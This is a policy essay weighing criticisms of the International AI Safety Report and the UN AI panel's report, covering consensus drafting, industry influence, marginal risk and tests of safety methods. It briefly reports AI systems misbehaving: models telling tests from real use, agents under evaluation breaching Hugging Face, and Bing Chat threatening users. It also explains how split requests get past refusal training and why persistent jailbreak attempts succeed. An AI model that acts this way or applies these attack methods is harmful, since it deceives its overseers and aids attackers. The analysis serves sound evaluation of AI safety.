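Janků and colleagues, for example, judge the methods severely but do not accuse the interim report of 2024 of making anything look better than it is. They call training on human feedback, capability tests and interpretability research "useful and meaningful" but say that fundamental limitations prevent all three from giving strong assurances against harm from advanced AI. They also accuse the industry of "safety washing", or presenting improvements in capability as progress in safety. They rely on the interim report for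 their account of the risks, including its view that risk assessment methods are immature.

Janków's group also proposes a different remedy from Dobbe's. They think AI safety has too much engineering, in the sense of reactive fixes for known faults, and they want a science that can predict faults in advance. Dobbe wants more engineering that starts with the whole system. Both would agree that current methods are inadequate, but a government that followed Janków's group would spend its money on basic research, while one that followed Dobbe would probably spend it on the places where people use AI.

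*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) comes closest to challenging the official reports on defence in depth. It examines whether different safety techniques fail in the same ways, which the reports do not measure. The paper still favours layering techniques over relying on any single one, and it cites the 2025 edition to support its view that known methods are not completely trustworthy.

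Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, a senior adviser to the 2025 edition, has taken part in a harsh judgement of interpretability. He sits on the expert panel of an institute that reviewed AI companies in July 2026. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute gave the companies credit for interpretability research and for monitoring their models' written reasoning, but called these measures inadequate to stop a sufficiently capable system from escaping human control. Axios adds that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that the panel's members share significant concerns about advanced AI. The institute was criticising the companies' conduct, and neither edition of the official report claims that interpretability could prevent such an escape.

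One likely reason for the lack of specific complaints is that the reports themselves state the limits of almost every method, leaving sceptical researchers little to correct. At least one news outlet, Heise, also read the 2026 edition as gloomy, running the headline "Existing AI safety practices are insufficient". Ministers may have read it differently, but no named critic has yet based an objection on the warnings that the summaries leave out.

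### The charge of blandness

The UN panel's preliminary report drew a much angrier response, on a different subject. Manushya Foundation's *Statement on the preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel* calls the report a "citation collage" that turns its own evidence into "corporate speak". It complains that the panel's 40 members produced a document with 386 references but never committed to a conclusion. The foundation, an advocacy group, had opposed creating the panel because it thought the panel would duplicate the work of existing UN bodies.

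The panel reports that the United States hosts three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing and that private firms produce 91 per cent of notable models. Manushya Foundation objects that the panel describes this as a divide between countries, when the more important divide is between the people who own the technology and everyone else. The foundation wants the panel to make the ownership and business model of the large technology companies its central finding.

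Part of this complaint is about the panel's mandate, which is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, does discuss the concentration of power in public. In *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview published by Transformer, he says that the use of AI to create monopolies, or to strengthen politicians against their opponents, gets less attention than it deserves.

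In the statement, Manushya Foundation does not claim that the panel overrated alignment training, filters, interpretability or any other safety method, and it accepts that "the science is real". It comes closest to the subject in a passage on children, where it notes that the panel documents how chatbots flatter users and keep them talking, and that the panel's answer is age checks, restricted features for minors and legal incentives for safer design. The foundation expects the harm to continue despite any restrictions, as long as companies make money from lonely people's attention.

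## Objections that the reports were too pessimistic or speculative

People often conflate three objections to the reports: that the risks they describe are speculative, that attention to those risks distracts from harms AI is already causing, and that the reports judge safety methods too harshly. Only the third is about how mature the methods are. A minister could think an AI takeover is far-fetched and still accept that skilled attackers get past today's filters.

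### Speculative risks

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both contributed to the official reports, give a careful version of the complaint about speculation in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They treat AI as a powerful but ordinary technology, like electricity or the internet, and not as a potential superintelligence. They say that by far the most speculative risk they discuss is catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system causes a catastrophe because it acts against the intent of its developer or user.

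They define a speculative risk as one where nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, but more research might settle the question. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the earth in 2032. The asteroid was already either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled which. Nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because its probability depends mostly on events that haven't happened yet.

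A speculative risk can therefore turn out to be real, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this one because of how organisations adopt technology. They argue that a robot that broke traffic laws when told to fetch paperclips "as quickly as possible" would be sent back for more development long before anyone let it make important decisions. They accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but consider it an engineering problem that developers can work on.

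This argument assumes that a system's behaviour in minor jobs predicts its behaviour in major ones. The 2026 edition found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which weakens that assumption. Systems can also cause harm before they are adopted, as when agents that OpenAI was still evaluating breached Hugging Face.

The essay criticizes the idea of a coming superintelligence, not the official reports. Other critics of speculation also focus on other texts. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) attacks the forecast "AI 2027" and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argues that by November 2025 nobody had observed the sustained self-improvement their scenarios depend on.

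Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold but unsubstantiated claims, such as that machines will become conscious or aware of their own mortality. They kept only papers whose main subject was existential risk. A study of how often jailbreaks succeed would not normally have qualified, so their findings have little bearing on the evidence about safety methods.

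Kapoor called the 2025 edition an important evidence-based overview, according to Ali in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*. He complained that the wider debate had shifted from evidence towards speculation and existential risk. He also found it useful that the report set out where experts disagree. The 2024 interim report had done this too. Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* described its differing opinions on the likelihood of mass unemployment, AI-enabled terrorism and loss of control.

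### The evidence dilemma as a reply

The reports respond to the charge of speculation by pointing to the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting early on thin evidence and waiting until it may be too late. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* says the UN panel makes the same argument.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, add that the evidence governments are waiting for is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose. After Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also learn more about harms that are easy to measure. It is fairly easy to catch a model making openly prejudiced statements, but much harder to detect subtler associations in how it describes people.

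Past success can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and engineers discounted warnings partly because of that record. Casper and colleagues also compare some calls for more evidence to the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation.

They mainly propose making evidence easier to obtain, through 15 regulatory goals for identifying and studying risks. They argue that postponing transparency rules because the evidence is too weak is counterproductive. This is convincing, because without such rules the evidence may never appear. The argument is less useful to a government considering a ban on some kind of model, where a mistake would do much more harm.

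Narayanan and Kapoor support many of the same measures as the more cautious camp, including transparency requirements, reports of adverse events and protection for whistleblowers. The two sides disagree about restricting who may build or release powerful models. The evidence dilemma can't settle that disagreement, because it applies to any feared harm for which evidence might arrive late. It is a reason to prepare for a risk, but it doesn't make the risk more likely.

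Selective disclosure also affects the evidence on safety methods. The 2026 edition's chart of falling success rates for prompt injection uses figures from developers. If companies publish good results more readily than bad ones, a report that relies on their figures will tend to overrate the methods rather than underrate them.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor has also argued for making claims about risk more precise by estimating marginal risk, the harm that AI adds to what existing tools already allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to compare open-weight models with closed models and older technologies such as web search. If a model gives a would-be attacker only the information a search engine would, its marginal risk is close to zero, even if its answer looks alarming.

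The 2025 edition includes this argument. Ali reports that Kapoor led its section on open models and made the case for marginal risk in his contribution. He gives the example of a 2023 class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which showed that malicious people could use a language model to create a biological weapon. He said all the information involved was also on Wikipedia.

Kapoor and Bommasani's group looked at seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams, cyberattacks and biological weapons. They found that in most cases earlier studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk, so it could be high or low. They did consider it low in some cases, such as using AI to find software flaws, because automated tools for this had long existed.

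Kapoor and Narayanan are now more guarded about cyberattacks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 reply to the writer Derek Thompson, they still point out that such tools have outperformed people for years. But they say AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders, with schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk.

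Others have used marginal risk as a condition for regulating. In a post quoted by Casper and colleagues, Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand the marginal risks of AI. This condition could work badly if governments apply it to one model at a time. Once anybody can download a model, it becomes one of the existing tools against which people judge the next, so a long series of releases could add a great deal of risk even if each added very little.

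Marginal risk affects how much harm results when a safeguard fails, but not how often it fails. A filter that blocks information already on Wikipedia prevents almost no harm, even if nobody ever gets past it. So the 2026 edition could be correct that attackers "still succeed at a high rate" even if most of those successes do little damage.

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial relevant to one claimed risk, that AI can help people with no laboratory experience do dangerous biology. Among the 153 novices in the trial, 5.2 per cent of those with AI help completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it. That is roughly four people against five if the groups were about the same size. The result does not support the idea that AI readily turns novices into competent laboratory workers. However, so few people finished that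 the trial can't rule out a modest benefit, and the models dated from mid-2025.

The trial does not show whether safety methods work. Novices may fail because a model refuses to help, because its help is poor, or because they lack the practical skill to follow good instructions. Only a refusal would mean that a safeguard had worked. To measure a safeguard's effect, researchers would have to compare similar groups using the same model with and without the safeguard.

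### Attention to present harms

The complaint that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms is older than the official reports. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how public debate handles risk, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. The paper replies that people can care about both, and that the two are connected because the same regulation must address both.

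Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) is more moderate. It accepts that existential risks need attention eventually, but argues that policymakers and researchers should devote most of their limited resources to more urgent harms. El Louadi thinks talk of existential risk does harm beyond the lost time and money. He argues that large companies can present themselves as the only credible guardians of safety and so escape competition and privacy law, while the public comes to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse. He doesn't measure how much attention or money such talk has diverted.

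Narayanan and Kapoor offer a better reason to think governments can't simply do both. Some defences against one danger make the other worse. A government that fears a superintelligence may want only a few closely watched companies to have powerful models. If AI is an ordinary technology, that policy concentrates power in those companies and leaves many services exposed to flaws in the same model. Encouraging open-weight models would spread power more widely, but Narayanan and Kapoor concede that it could also make a superintelligence harder to control.

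The conflict is about restrictions on models, so it doesn't extend to every safety policy. They list several measures that would help whichever view is right, such as early warning systems and more research on risks.

The complaint fits the 2026 edition of the official reports better than the previous one, because the 2026 edition left out subjects such as bias and copyright. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues have also objected to putting catastrophic risk first. Computer Weekly reported that Marietje Schaake of Stanford University welcomed the interim report in 2024 and called for both action on present harms, such as bias and disinformation, and preparation for more powerful systems.

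The 2026 edition's judgements of safety methods could be right even if it chose the wrong subjects. Leaving out copyright, for example, doesn't make its account of jailbreaks more pessimistic. But its choice of subjects could affect which methods governments fund, since a government that reads mainly about biological weapons may spend little on detecting biased hiring software.

### The verdict on safety methods

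Narayanan and Kapoor also come close to saying that experts judge the methods too harshly. They object that people sometimes measure technical safety research against an unrealistic goal, guaranteeing that a future superintelligence will be aligned with human values. The problem remains unsolved by that standard, but they think the research has produced "a great abundance of ideas" for helping developers and users make accidents less likely.

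Some of these ideas are specific to AI. One model can check the actions another proposes, an agent can refer a decision to a person when it is unsure, and a simpler, more reliable system can oversee a more capable one. Other ideas come from older kinds of engineering. Circuit breakers stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold. The principle of least privilege limits each part of a system to the access it needs. Designers can also make an agent's actions reversible.

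The objection applies to few of the sentences in dispute. Only one of the ten main judgements is about guarantees, and there the 2025 edition compares AI with other safety-critical fields, not with an imagined superintelligence. Most of the others concern whether a method works in real use or against attackers, which is close to the practical standard that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer. Having many ideas doesn't settle whether they meet that standard, because they may work in research and still fail when somebody tries to defeat them.

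"AI as Normal Technology" is more pessimistic than the reports about one method, training models to refuse misuse. It calls this method "extremely brittle" and says the problem is unlikely to be fixed, because whether a request is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks. For example, an attacker who wants to trick a company's employee might ask a model to summarise social media profiles and then, separately, to write a persuasive email. Each request looks innocent, and the model can't tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Giving the model more personal data about its users might help it judge, but would break the principle of least privilege and create new opportunities for data theft.

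Narayanan and Kapoor credit this training with reducing harmful and biased outputs and hindering casual attackers, but they would put the main defences outside the model. They would counter fraudulent emails with measures such as software that scans incoming mail, browsers that block malicious sites, and staff training. They would guard against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking access to dangerous materials. Some of these defences have been used against human attackers for decades, so the case for them doesn't depend on new AI research.

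The 2026 edition also includes measures of this kind among its layers of defence. Dobbe likewise wants to look beyond the model. He is more pessimistic than Narayanan and Kapoor about general-purpose AI, but much of their practical advice overlaps, and all three draw on system safety. A reader who accepts this approach could conclude that the reports give too little space to the defences most likely to work. This criticism differs from the claim that the reports underrate the methods they do describe.

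The outside defences that Kapoor and Narayanan offer as an alternative to better models are also far from mature, at least in the places that need them most. Security experts learned to live with earlier automated attacks, partly by using the same tools to find flaws first, but Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading online shops and search engines. An attacker can also use a new AI capability immediately, while a hospital may take years to improve its defences. They describe governments' efforts so far as underwhelming, partly because this approach needs many agencies to cooperate and spend money.

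### Falling failure rates

El Louadi writes that standard techniques have cut the measured rate of catastrophic failures by orders of magnitude every year. Evidence of such a rapid decline would challenge the reports more directly, because a pessimistic assessment would soon be out of date. But he gives no source for the figure at that point and doesn't define a catastrophic failure.

Two orders of magnitude is a factor of 100. If half of all attacks on a model succeeded, a fall of that size would leave one success in 200, and another a year later would leave one in 20,000. The 2026 edition's chart of prompt injection shows a smaller decline. Other kinds of failure may have declined faster, but El Louadi would need to say which and by how much.

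He is right that the direction of change matters, because a government deciding whether to rely on a method in two years needs to know whether it is improving, not only that it is unreliable today. But the reports do describe improvement, both in the general reliability of AI systems and in their resistance to prompt injection.

Harm may also grow even as the failure rate falls. If an agent fails a tenth as often but people use it for 20 times as many tasks, the number of failures doubles. Success with current models also doesn't show that the same techniques will work on much more capable ones, which may fail in different ways. El Louadi believes the trend contradicts predictions that misalignment will become intractable beyond some level of capability. Yet in his own table he rates the tractability of superintelligence misalignment as "near-zero", so he doesn't seem to think anyone could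 solve that problem today either.

People who are sceptical about the risks often take a fairly bleak view of the safety methods too. Brookings' 2025 commentary calls alignment "a major unsolved problem" and says that building generally intelligent systems without progress on it would be extremely risky. The commentary is reassuring only about timing, because it assumes that such systems are remote and that improvement has slowed. That assumption now looks weaker, since Bengio said when the 2026 edition appeared that the evidence showed no slowdown over the previous year. If there is less time than the commentary assumed, its view of alignment is a reason for more concern about the methods.

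### The United States and the 2026 edition

The most prominent refusal to endorse the reports came from the United States. In February 2026 Bengio confirmed that it had declined to back the new edition, although the previous one had carried the name of the US Department of Commerce. He said it had commented on earlier versions but would not sign the final one.

The department did not respond to a request for comment, and it is not known whether the US government disliked the content or was simply withdrawing from international agreements. In January the United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. It also voted against the membership of the UN panel the month the 2026 edition came out. A year earlier, at the Paris summit, Vice President J.D. Vance had signalled a shift from AI safety to seizing AI's opportunities. Ali reports that Kapoor saw the speech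 partly as a reaction to the idea that making AI safer means shutting it down, but warned that disavowing safety would encourage companies to take more risks.

We can't tell from the American refusal to sign the report whether officials thought it too gloomy. They named no sentence they considered wrong and offered no contrary evidence in public, so the refusal can't count as a scientific objection. It also didn't give Washington control over the text, since Bengio and colleagues say the experts had full discretion over the content. The American comments on the drafts would be more informative, because they might show whether officials disputed any judgement about safety methods and whether the writers changed it in response.

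## What the record shows about consensus drafting and industry input

A critic would need evidence that someone pressed for different wording, and that the writers accepted it, to show that consensus drafting or company input distorted a report. The published record contains a lot about who could comment on drafts of the *International AI Safety Report* but very little about what they asked for. It contains less on both points for the UN panel.

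### How a draft becomes final

Bengio and colleagues report that outside specialists read early drafts of the 2026 edition. The writers then sent a consolidated draft to the nominated Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society organisations. The writers and the chair considered the comments and incorporated them "where appropriate", but they did not need any reviewer's approval.

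Under the UK government's 2024 rules for the first two reports, the advisory panel meets at least twice during work on each report, and the secretariat collates its comments and coordinates the edits. The chair and secretariat try to bring the members to a consensus, but if they fail, the chair decides. Members then see a near-final version, and anyone who still disagrees can have that view noted in a footnote or appendix.

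A government's nominee therefore has no veto. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes a different procedure at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where representatives of 195 governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. One government can block a sentence there until the others agree to weaken it. An objector to the AI report can only persuade the chair or dissent in public. The writers still have some reason to compromise, since under the rules the chair should seek consensus, and a report that many governments disowned would be of little use.

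Ireland's representative published a brief dissent in the 2024 interim report, objecting that its general tone was "excessively negative", according to Pouget and colleagues. For the full edition, Ireland's panel member was Ciarán Seoighe of the funding agency Research Ireland. He says in Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025) that Irish experts objected to how earlier drafts treated human rights, and that the team dealt with the objection in later versions. Neither objection was about how well a safety method works, but the second shows that a nominee's comments on drafts could change the text.

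It is also debatable whether the series is a consensus exercise at all. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, who was in the writing group for both full editions, thinks it is mainly a synthesis of evidence. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), he argues that no proper process yet exists for forming a scientific consensus on AI policy and that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, should start one. If he is right about the series, the charge that consensus softens findings fits the UN panel better, because its members claim a "broad consensus".

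Giving the chair the last word also risks tilting the text towards his own views. Bengio often warns about catastrophic harm from AI, so such a bias would probably make the methods look worse. He labelled one addition as his own, so readers can allow for his views there. After work on the 2025 edition had ended, OpenAI announced strong test results for its model o3, and Bengio added a "Chair's note" warning that the results could have profound implications for AI risks.

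### Industry and government influence

When the UK government published the 2025 edition, it said there was "no industry or government influence over the content". In the next two sentences, it credited industry leaders with "valuable input" and said the chair and writers had included feedback "where needed". Taken literally, these statements contradict each other. The government probably meant that no company or government could decide what went into the report, a weaker claim that the drafting rules support.

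Both editions name the organisations that reviewed them.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 14 | 18 |
| Civil society organisations | 19 | 30 |
| Companies on both lists | Advai, Anthropic, Cohere, Deloitte, G42, Google DeepMind, Harmony Intelligence, Hugging Face, IBM, Meta, Microsoft | The same 11 |
| Companies on one list only | Lelapa AI, Shutterstock, Zhipu | Digital Umuganda, Domyn, HumAIn, LG AI Research, Naver, OpenAI, Qhala |

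The lists show that these companies had access to the writers before publication, but not whether any company asked for a softer judgement or only corrected a date. The government's statement is even weaker evidence, because the government ran the secretariat and was vouching for its own process.

The division between industry and civil society is also not clear-cut. The 2026 civil society list includes NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry. AI Forum New Zealand is on the civil society list in both editions, and the committee that wrote its 2024 response included people from the telecoms company Spark and the engineering firm Mott MacDonald. The forum says it was one of 80 organisations invited to contribute, although only 33 are thanked in the 2025 edition.

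The forum is one of the few reviewers to have described its comments. It raised the harm that biased algorithms do to Māori and other Indigenous peoples, the need for better data governance, and the convergence of AI with robotics. In its account, the forum does not mention the maturity of safety methods. It also calls the process confidential, which may be why so few reviewers have described their comments.

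Even if companies pressed for changes, they would not all have wanted the same ones. A developer that fears regulation has a reason to want its safeguards to look good. Advai, which sells AI testing, may benefit if existing safeguards look inadequate, and a company that keeps its models closed may welcome criticism of open-weight models.

The judgement on open-weight models allows a rough check of industry influence. Meta has released many such models and Hugging Face distributes them, so both had an interest in a mild verdict. Both reviewed the 2026 edition, but the unhedged phrase "fundamental limitations" still appears in section 3.3. This is some evidence that companies could not soften whatever they disliked. However, the phrase is missing from the executive summary, where a company would most want to avoid it. The companies' comments might show whether anyone asked to leave it out.

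No member of either edition's writing group lists a developer of leading AI models as an affiliation. Some people in other roles had links to industry. Japan's nominee to the 2025 panel, Hiroaki Kitano, came from Sony, and Pascale Fung was a senior adviser to that edition before she took a job at Meta. The UK's rules call for transparency about contributors' interests, but the contributor lists give only institutions, not shareholdings, consulting work or research grants. The 2026 edition's acknowledgements also include about 70 informal reviewers without naming their employers.

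The claim that governments had no influence is harder to defend. The American nominee to the 2025 panel, Saif Khan, worked at the Department of Commerce, and the British nominee was chief scientific adviser at the department responsible for the report. Both could comment on drafts. That doesn't mean they distorted the report, since reviews exist to let informed people change the text.

Companies have a clearer influence through the evidence they publish, including the figures behind the 2026 edition's chart of prompt injection. A panel that showed no drafts to companies would still depend on this evidence, because outsiders often can't run the same tests.

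### Tucker and Dignum on the UN panel

The most direct criticism of how an official assessment was made came a week after the UN report, when five researchers at the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden published *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They argue that the panel has not shown how it secures its independence from companies or governments.

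They object that the panel presents a "smoothed broad consensus", although its mandate includes documenting scientific disagreements. They quote the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) as noting only that "no member endorses every point". The report actually states that no member "is expected to endorse every single point", so some members may agree with all of it. The criticism still holds, because the disclaimer doesn't identify the disputed points or state how many of the 40 members objected to them.

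In the executive summary, the panel nonetheless calls evaluation methods "underdeveloped" and the institutions for independent assessment "embryonic". If this wording conceals a disagreement among members, those who gave way may have been the ones who think more highly of the methods.

Tucker and colleagues also accuse the panel of treating evidence inconsistently. The panel warns that AI developers carry out many safety assessments themselves. But its own claims about capabilities rest heavily on evidence from developers or people close to them, such as benchmark scores and an estimate of how quickly agents are learning to complete longer tasks. The critics want the panel to explain how it corrects for this.

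Their examples concern what AI can do, and errors there could easily make the report too pessimistic. A company has a commercial reason to exaggerate its models' abilities, and a panel that believed those claims would overstate the gap between capabilities and safeguards. A panel that uncritically used developers' figures on safeguards would understate the gap.

The panel lists its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which Tucker and colleagues describe as rooted in technology wealth. It doesn't state the amounts or any conditions, and the report contains no declarations of members' interests. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, members must disclose any interest that could create a conflict, but the UN doesn't say there whether it will publish the disclosures.

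Tucker and colleagues explain that the European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations of interests, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a committee review them. They think the UN panel should follow the stricter example. This is reasonable, especially as the panel includes people from the private sector, according to the UN's *Panel Members*. But they add that the missing details are "not evidence of capture", and they don't doubt the integrity of the members whose interests the report seems to reflect.

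Tucker and colleagues are less persuasive about the panel's independence from governments. They say it is unclear whether states filter the panel's findings, as they do with the IPCC's summary. The UN says in its FAQ that the findings are not subject to its review or approval, and the panel says it had full discretion over the content. A UN office with its own policy agenda does run the secretariat, and Tucker and colleagues want a firmer separation between the two. The three people who helped with drafting answer to the panel on matters of substance.

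Their remaining complaints are about priorities. They say the panel focuses mostly on frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and much less on the inequalities and widespread harms that existing systems cause. This focus matches the research interests of some prominent members, and the panel never explains how it ranked its topics. They also think the panel undervalues rules already in force, such as the EU's AI Act, and may encourage governments to improvise. They cite a US order in June 2026 that forced Anthropic to disable two models worldwide for 18 days.

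If these complaints about priorities are right, the panel was too pessimistic about existing regulation and perhaps too preoccupied with catastrophe. The complaints about consensus and evidence could mean that the panel was either too pessimistic or too optimistic. Tucker and colleagues do not claim that it overrated any particular safety method.

They propose that the panel publish its method for reaching conclusions, including what counts as consensus, along with records of its deliberations and its responses to outside experts. They also want competing views presented side by side, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, and pooled funding that ties no donor to a particular report. Haste may explain some of the gaps, since the panel wrote the report in three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. It says wider consultation with outside experts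 is still to come.

### Why consensus might soften a finding

Much of the thinking about how consensus can soften findings comes from climate science. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that the IPCC's emphasis on agreement drew attention to the outcomes scientists expected. They argued that once the IPCC put numbers on those outcomes, the numbers stuck in policymakers' minds, and more extreme possibilities got too little attention.

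Sea-level rise is the standard example. In IEEE Spectrum's *Climate Scientist Questions Consensus Process*, a climate scientist explains that the IPCC used models to project a rise of roughly 18 to 61 centimetres this century. Elsewhere in the same report, the IPCC said the models had limits, particularly for ice sheets, so the rise could be much higher. Someone who wanted to play down the danger could quote the range and leave out the warning.

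Other scientists disputed this account in a letter to the journal *Science*, accusing Oppenheimer's group of "several misleading statements" (excerpted in India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report*, 2008). They objected to the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk.

Scientists may also soften their findings without a committee. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), the climate scientist James Hansen said he thought individual researchers were too cautious. He accepted that caution has its merits but warned that too much of it could make future disasters unavoidable. When John Mercer suggested in 1978 that global warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet, Hansen recalled, some scientists called him alarmist, and people treated those critics as more authoritative. Hansen also had the impression that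 scientists who played down the dangers got research money more easily. Brysse and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to err towards less dramatic findings.

No government can veto the AI report, so its writers don't have to give up strong sentences to get it approved. But the procedure doesn't stop writers and reviewers from being cautious out of habit.

The analogy with climate science is also a poor guide to the direction of the error. For sea-level rise, the less dramatic finding is the more reassuring one, but a dramatic claim about a safety method can be optimistic or pessimistic. A cautious panel would avoid saying either that interpretability will never work or that it can certify a model as safe. Softening could therefore hide a method's weakness or its progress, and the most likely result is a vague sentence that both optimists and pessimists can accept.

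Ordinary scientific caution may even make the methods look worse than they are. Researchers usually expect someone who claims that a treatment works to prove it. A panel that judged a filter the same way would withhold credit until the evidence was strong. But if it demanded equally strong proof that the filter will fail against future attackers, it could underestimate the danger.

Climate assessments have had a related problem with remedies. According to the version of the limits-of-consensus argument published in Grist, most estimates of the cost of cutting emissions left out technical progress that the policies would stimulate, which would tend to make the cuts look more expensive. Likewise, a panel that judges safety methods only as they are today may lead governments to underestimate what more research could achieve.

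### Three tests for softening

An investigator could look for softening by comparing drafts with the final text, summaries with the chapters behind them, or a panel's wording with the range of opinion among experts outside it.

Comparing drafts with the final text would be the most direct test of whether review softened the assessments. The sign of softening would be a strong judgement that became weaker after review without new evidence. The reviewers' comments could then show who asked for the change and why. Neither series appears to have published its drafts or the comments on them. The UK's rules call for an open and publicly known process but don't require drafts or comments to be published.

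The 2024 interim report is public and the 2025 edition builds on it, but it is a poor substitute for a draft. Several months of new research separate the two, so a change in wording may only reflect new evidence. For now, the Irish objections are the best evidence of how comments affected the text. One changed the treatment of human rights, and the other was that the text was too gloomy.

The UK government said in 2024 that the IPCC's practice had helped inspire its principles for the report. According to Bommasani, the IPCC attaches dissenting comments from authors and reviewers to its reports and uses standard terms for likelihood, each tied to a numerical range. The UK's rules allow dissenting notes only from members of the advisory panel, so companies and campaign groups have no right to add one.

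The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended notes of dissent for the UN panel as well. It also suggested letting an advisory council revise the panel's language by a two-thirds vote, to encourage political support. The notes would make softened language easier to detect, but the council could use its vote to soften the language further. The UN says it does not review or approve the panel's findings, which suggests that it did not adopt the council proposal.

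Anyone can compare the summaries with the chapters, but the results are mixed because the summaries omit encouraging findings as well as warnings. Someone deliberately trying to make the methods look good would probably have kept the encouraging findings. The comparison can't detect softening that affected a chapter and its summary equally.

Comparing the panels with outside opinion would require surveying researchers about particular methods. Suppose 100 researchers estimate what share of attacks a filter would stop in real use, and half say 95 per cent while half say 15 per cent. A panel might write that the filter "offers partial protection", as it might if all 100 had said 55 per cent, the average of those estimates. That would be a fair summary if they had all said 55 per cent, but with the split it would describe a view that nobody holds and leave out a deep disagreement.

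A survey could also show researchers the panel's exact sentence and ask whether they would make it stronger or weaker. If most of them thought it too generous, that would support the charge of misstatement. If equal numbers wanted it stronger and weaker, the sentence might be vague but would not be biased. Tucker and colleagues cite no such survey.

*Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper, Mindermann and Galeev, 2026), a safety research agenda, can't serve as an independent check on the official reports, even though many experts contributed to it. Two of its lead writers also worked on those reports. Stephen Casper was in the writing group for both full editions, and Sören Mindermann was scientific lead of the first and an adviser on the second. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, who contributed to the agenda, were senior advisers to both editions. If the agenda and the official reports agree, that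 is partly because some of the same people worked on them.

Contributors to the series' 2025 edition say they "continue to disagree" on several questions, including how to reduce the risks, but give no numbers. Seoighe recalls that much of the argument was about how soon the risks might arrive, which has little to do with how well today's methods work.

The survey's results would depend heavily on who was asked. Researchers who build safeguards may know about progress that others have missed, but they also have a professional stake in it. People who break safeguards for a living see mostly failures. Surveying only one group could make a balanced report look biased.

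## Controlled tests of safety methods since the reports

Experiments are needed to show whether safety methods work, since a survey can only show whether researchers agree with the panels. Several groups have run such experiments since the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025. The 2026 edition drew on evidence published before December 2025, so results from 2025 mainly test the first edition's claims. Results from mid-2026 onwards test both editions and the UN panel's report.

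Most of the testers have some stake in the outcome. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested training methods for models like their own. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that has examined more than 30 leading AI systems. It sells no models, but some of its staff work in the report's secretariat, so any agreement between its findings and the report's is not fully independent.

### Resistance to malicious prompts

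Bengio's *Second Key Update* of November 2025 reports developers' own figures on prompt injection for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The attacks' success rate was "falling slightly", but an attacker given ten tries still succeeded about half the time. The highlights at the front of the update omit the word "slightly" but include the figure of one half.

Even a very low success rate per attempt gives little protection against a persistent attacker. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

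Safeguards can improve while attackers still defeat them. By the same formula, a 50 per cent chance of success over ten tries corresponds to about 6.7 per cent per try. If developers cut that to 1 per cent, the ten-try figure would fall to about 10 per cent, but an attacker with 100 tries would still usually get through. Keeping that attacker's chance below 5 per cent would require a safeguard that fails only about once in 2,000 tries.

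Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts, and one who repeats a hopeless approach will do worse. A developer can also limit attempts by suspending suspicious accounts. Some attacks work nearly every time once somebody has found them.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures how long an expert needs to find a "universal jailbreak", an attack that works across a wide range of malicious requests. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. Its experts needed 10 minutes for the first system and more than seven hours for the second, roughly 40 times as long. They expect a novice would take far longer.

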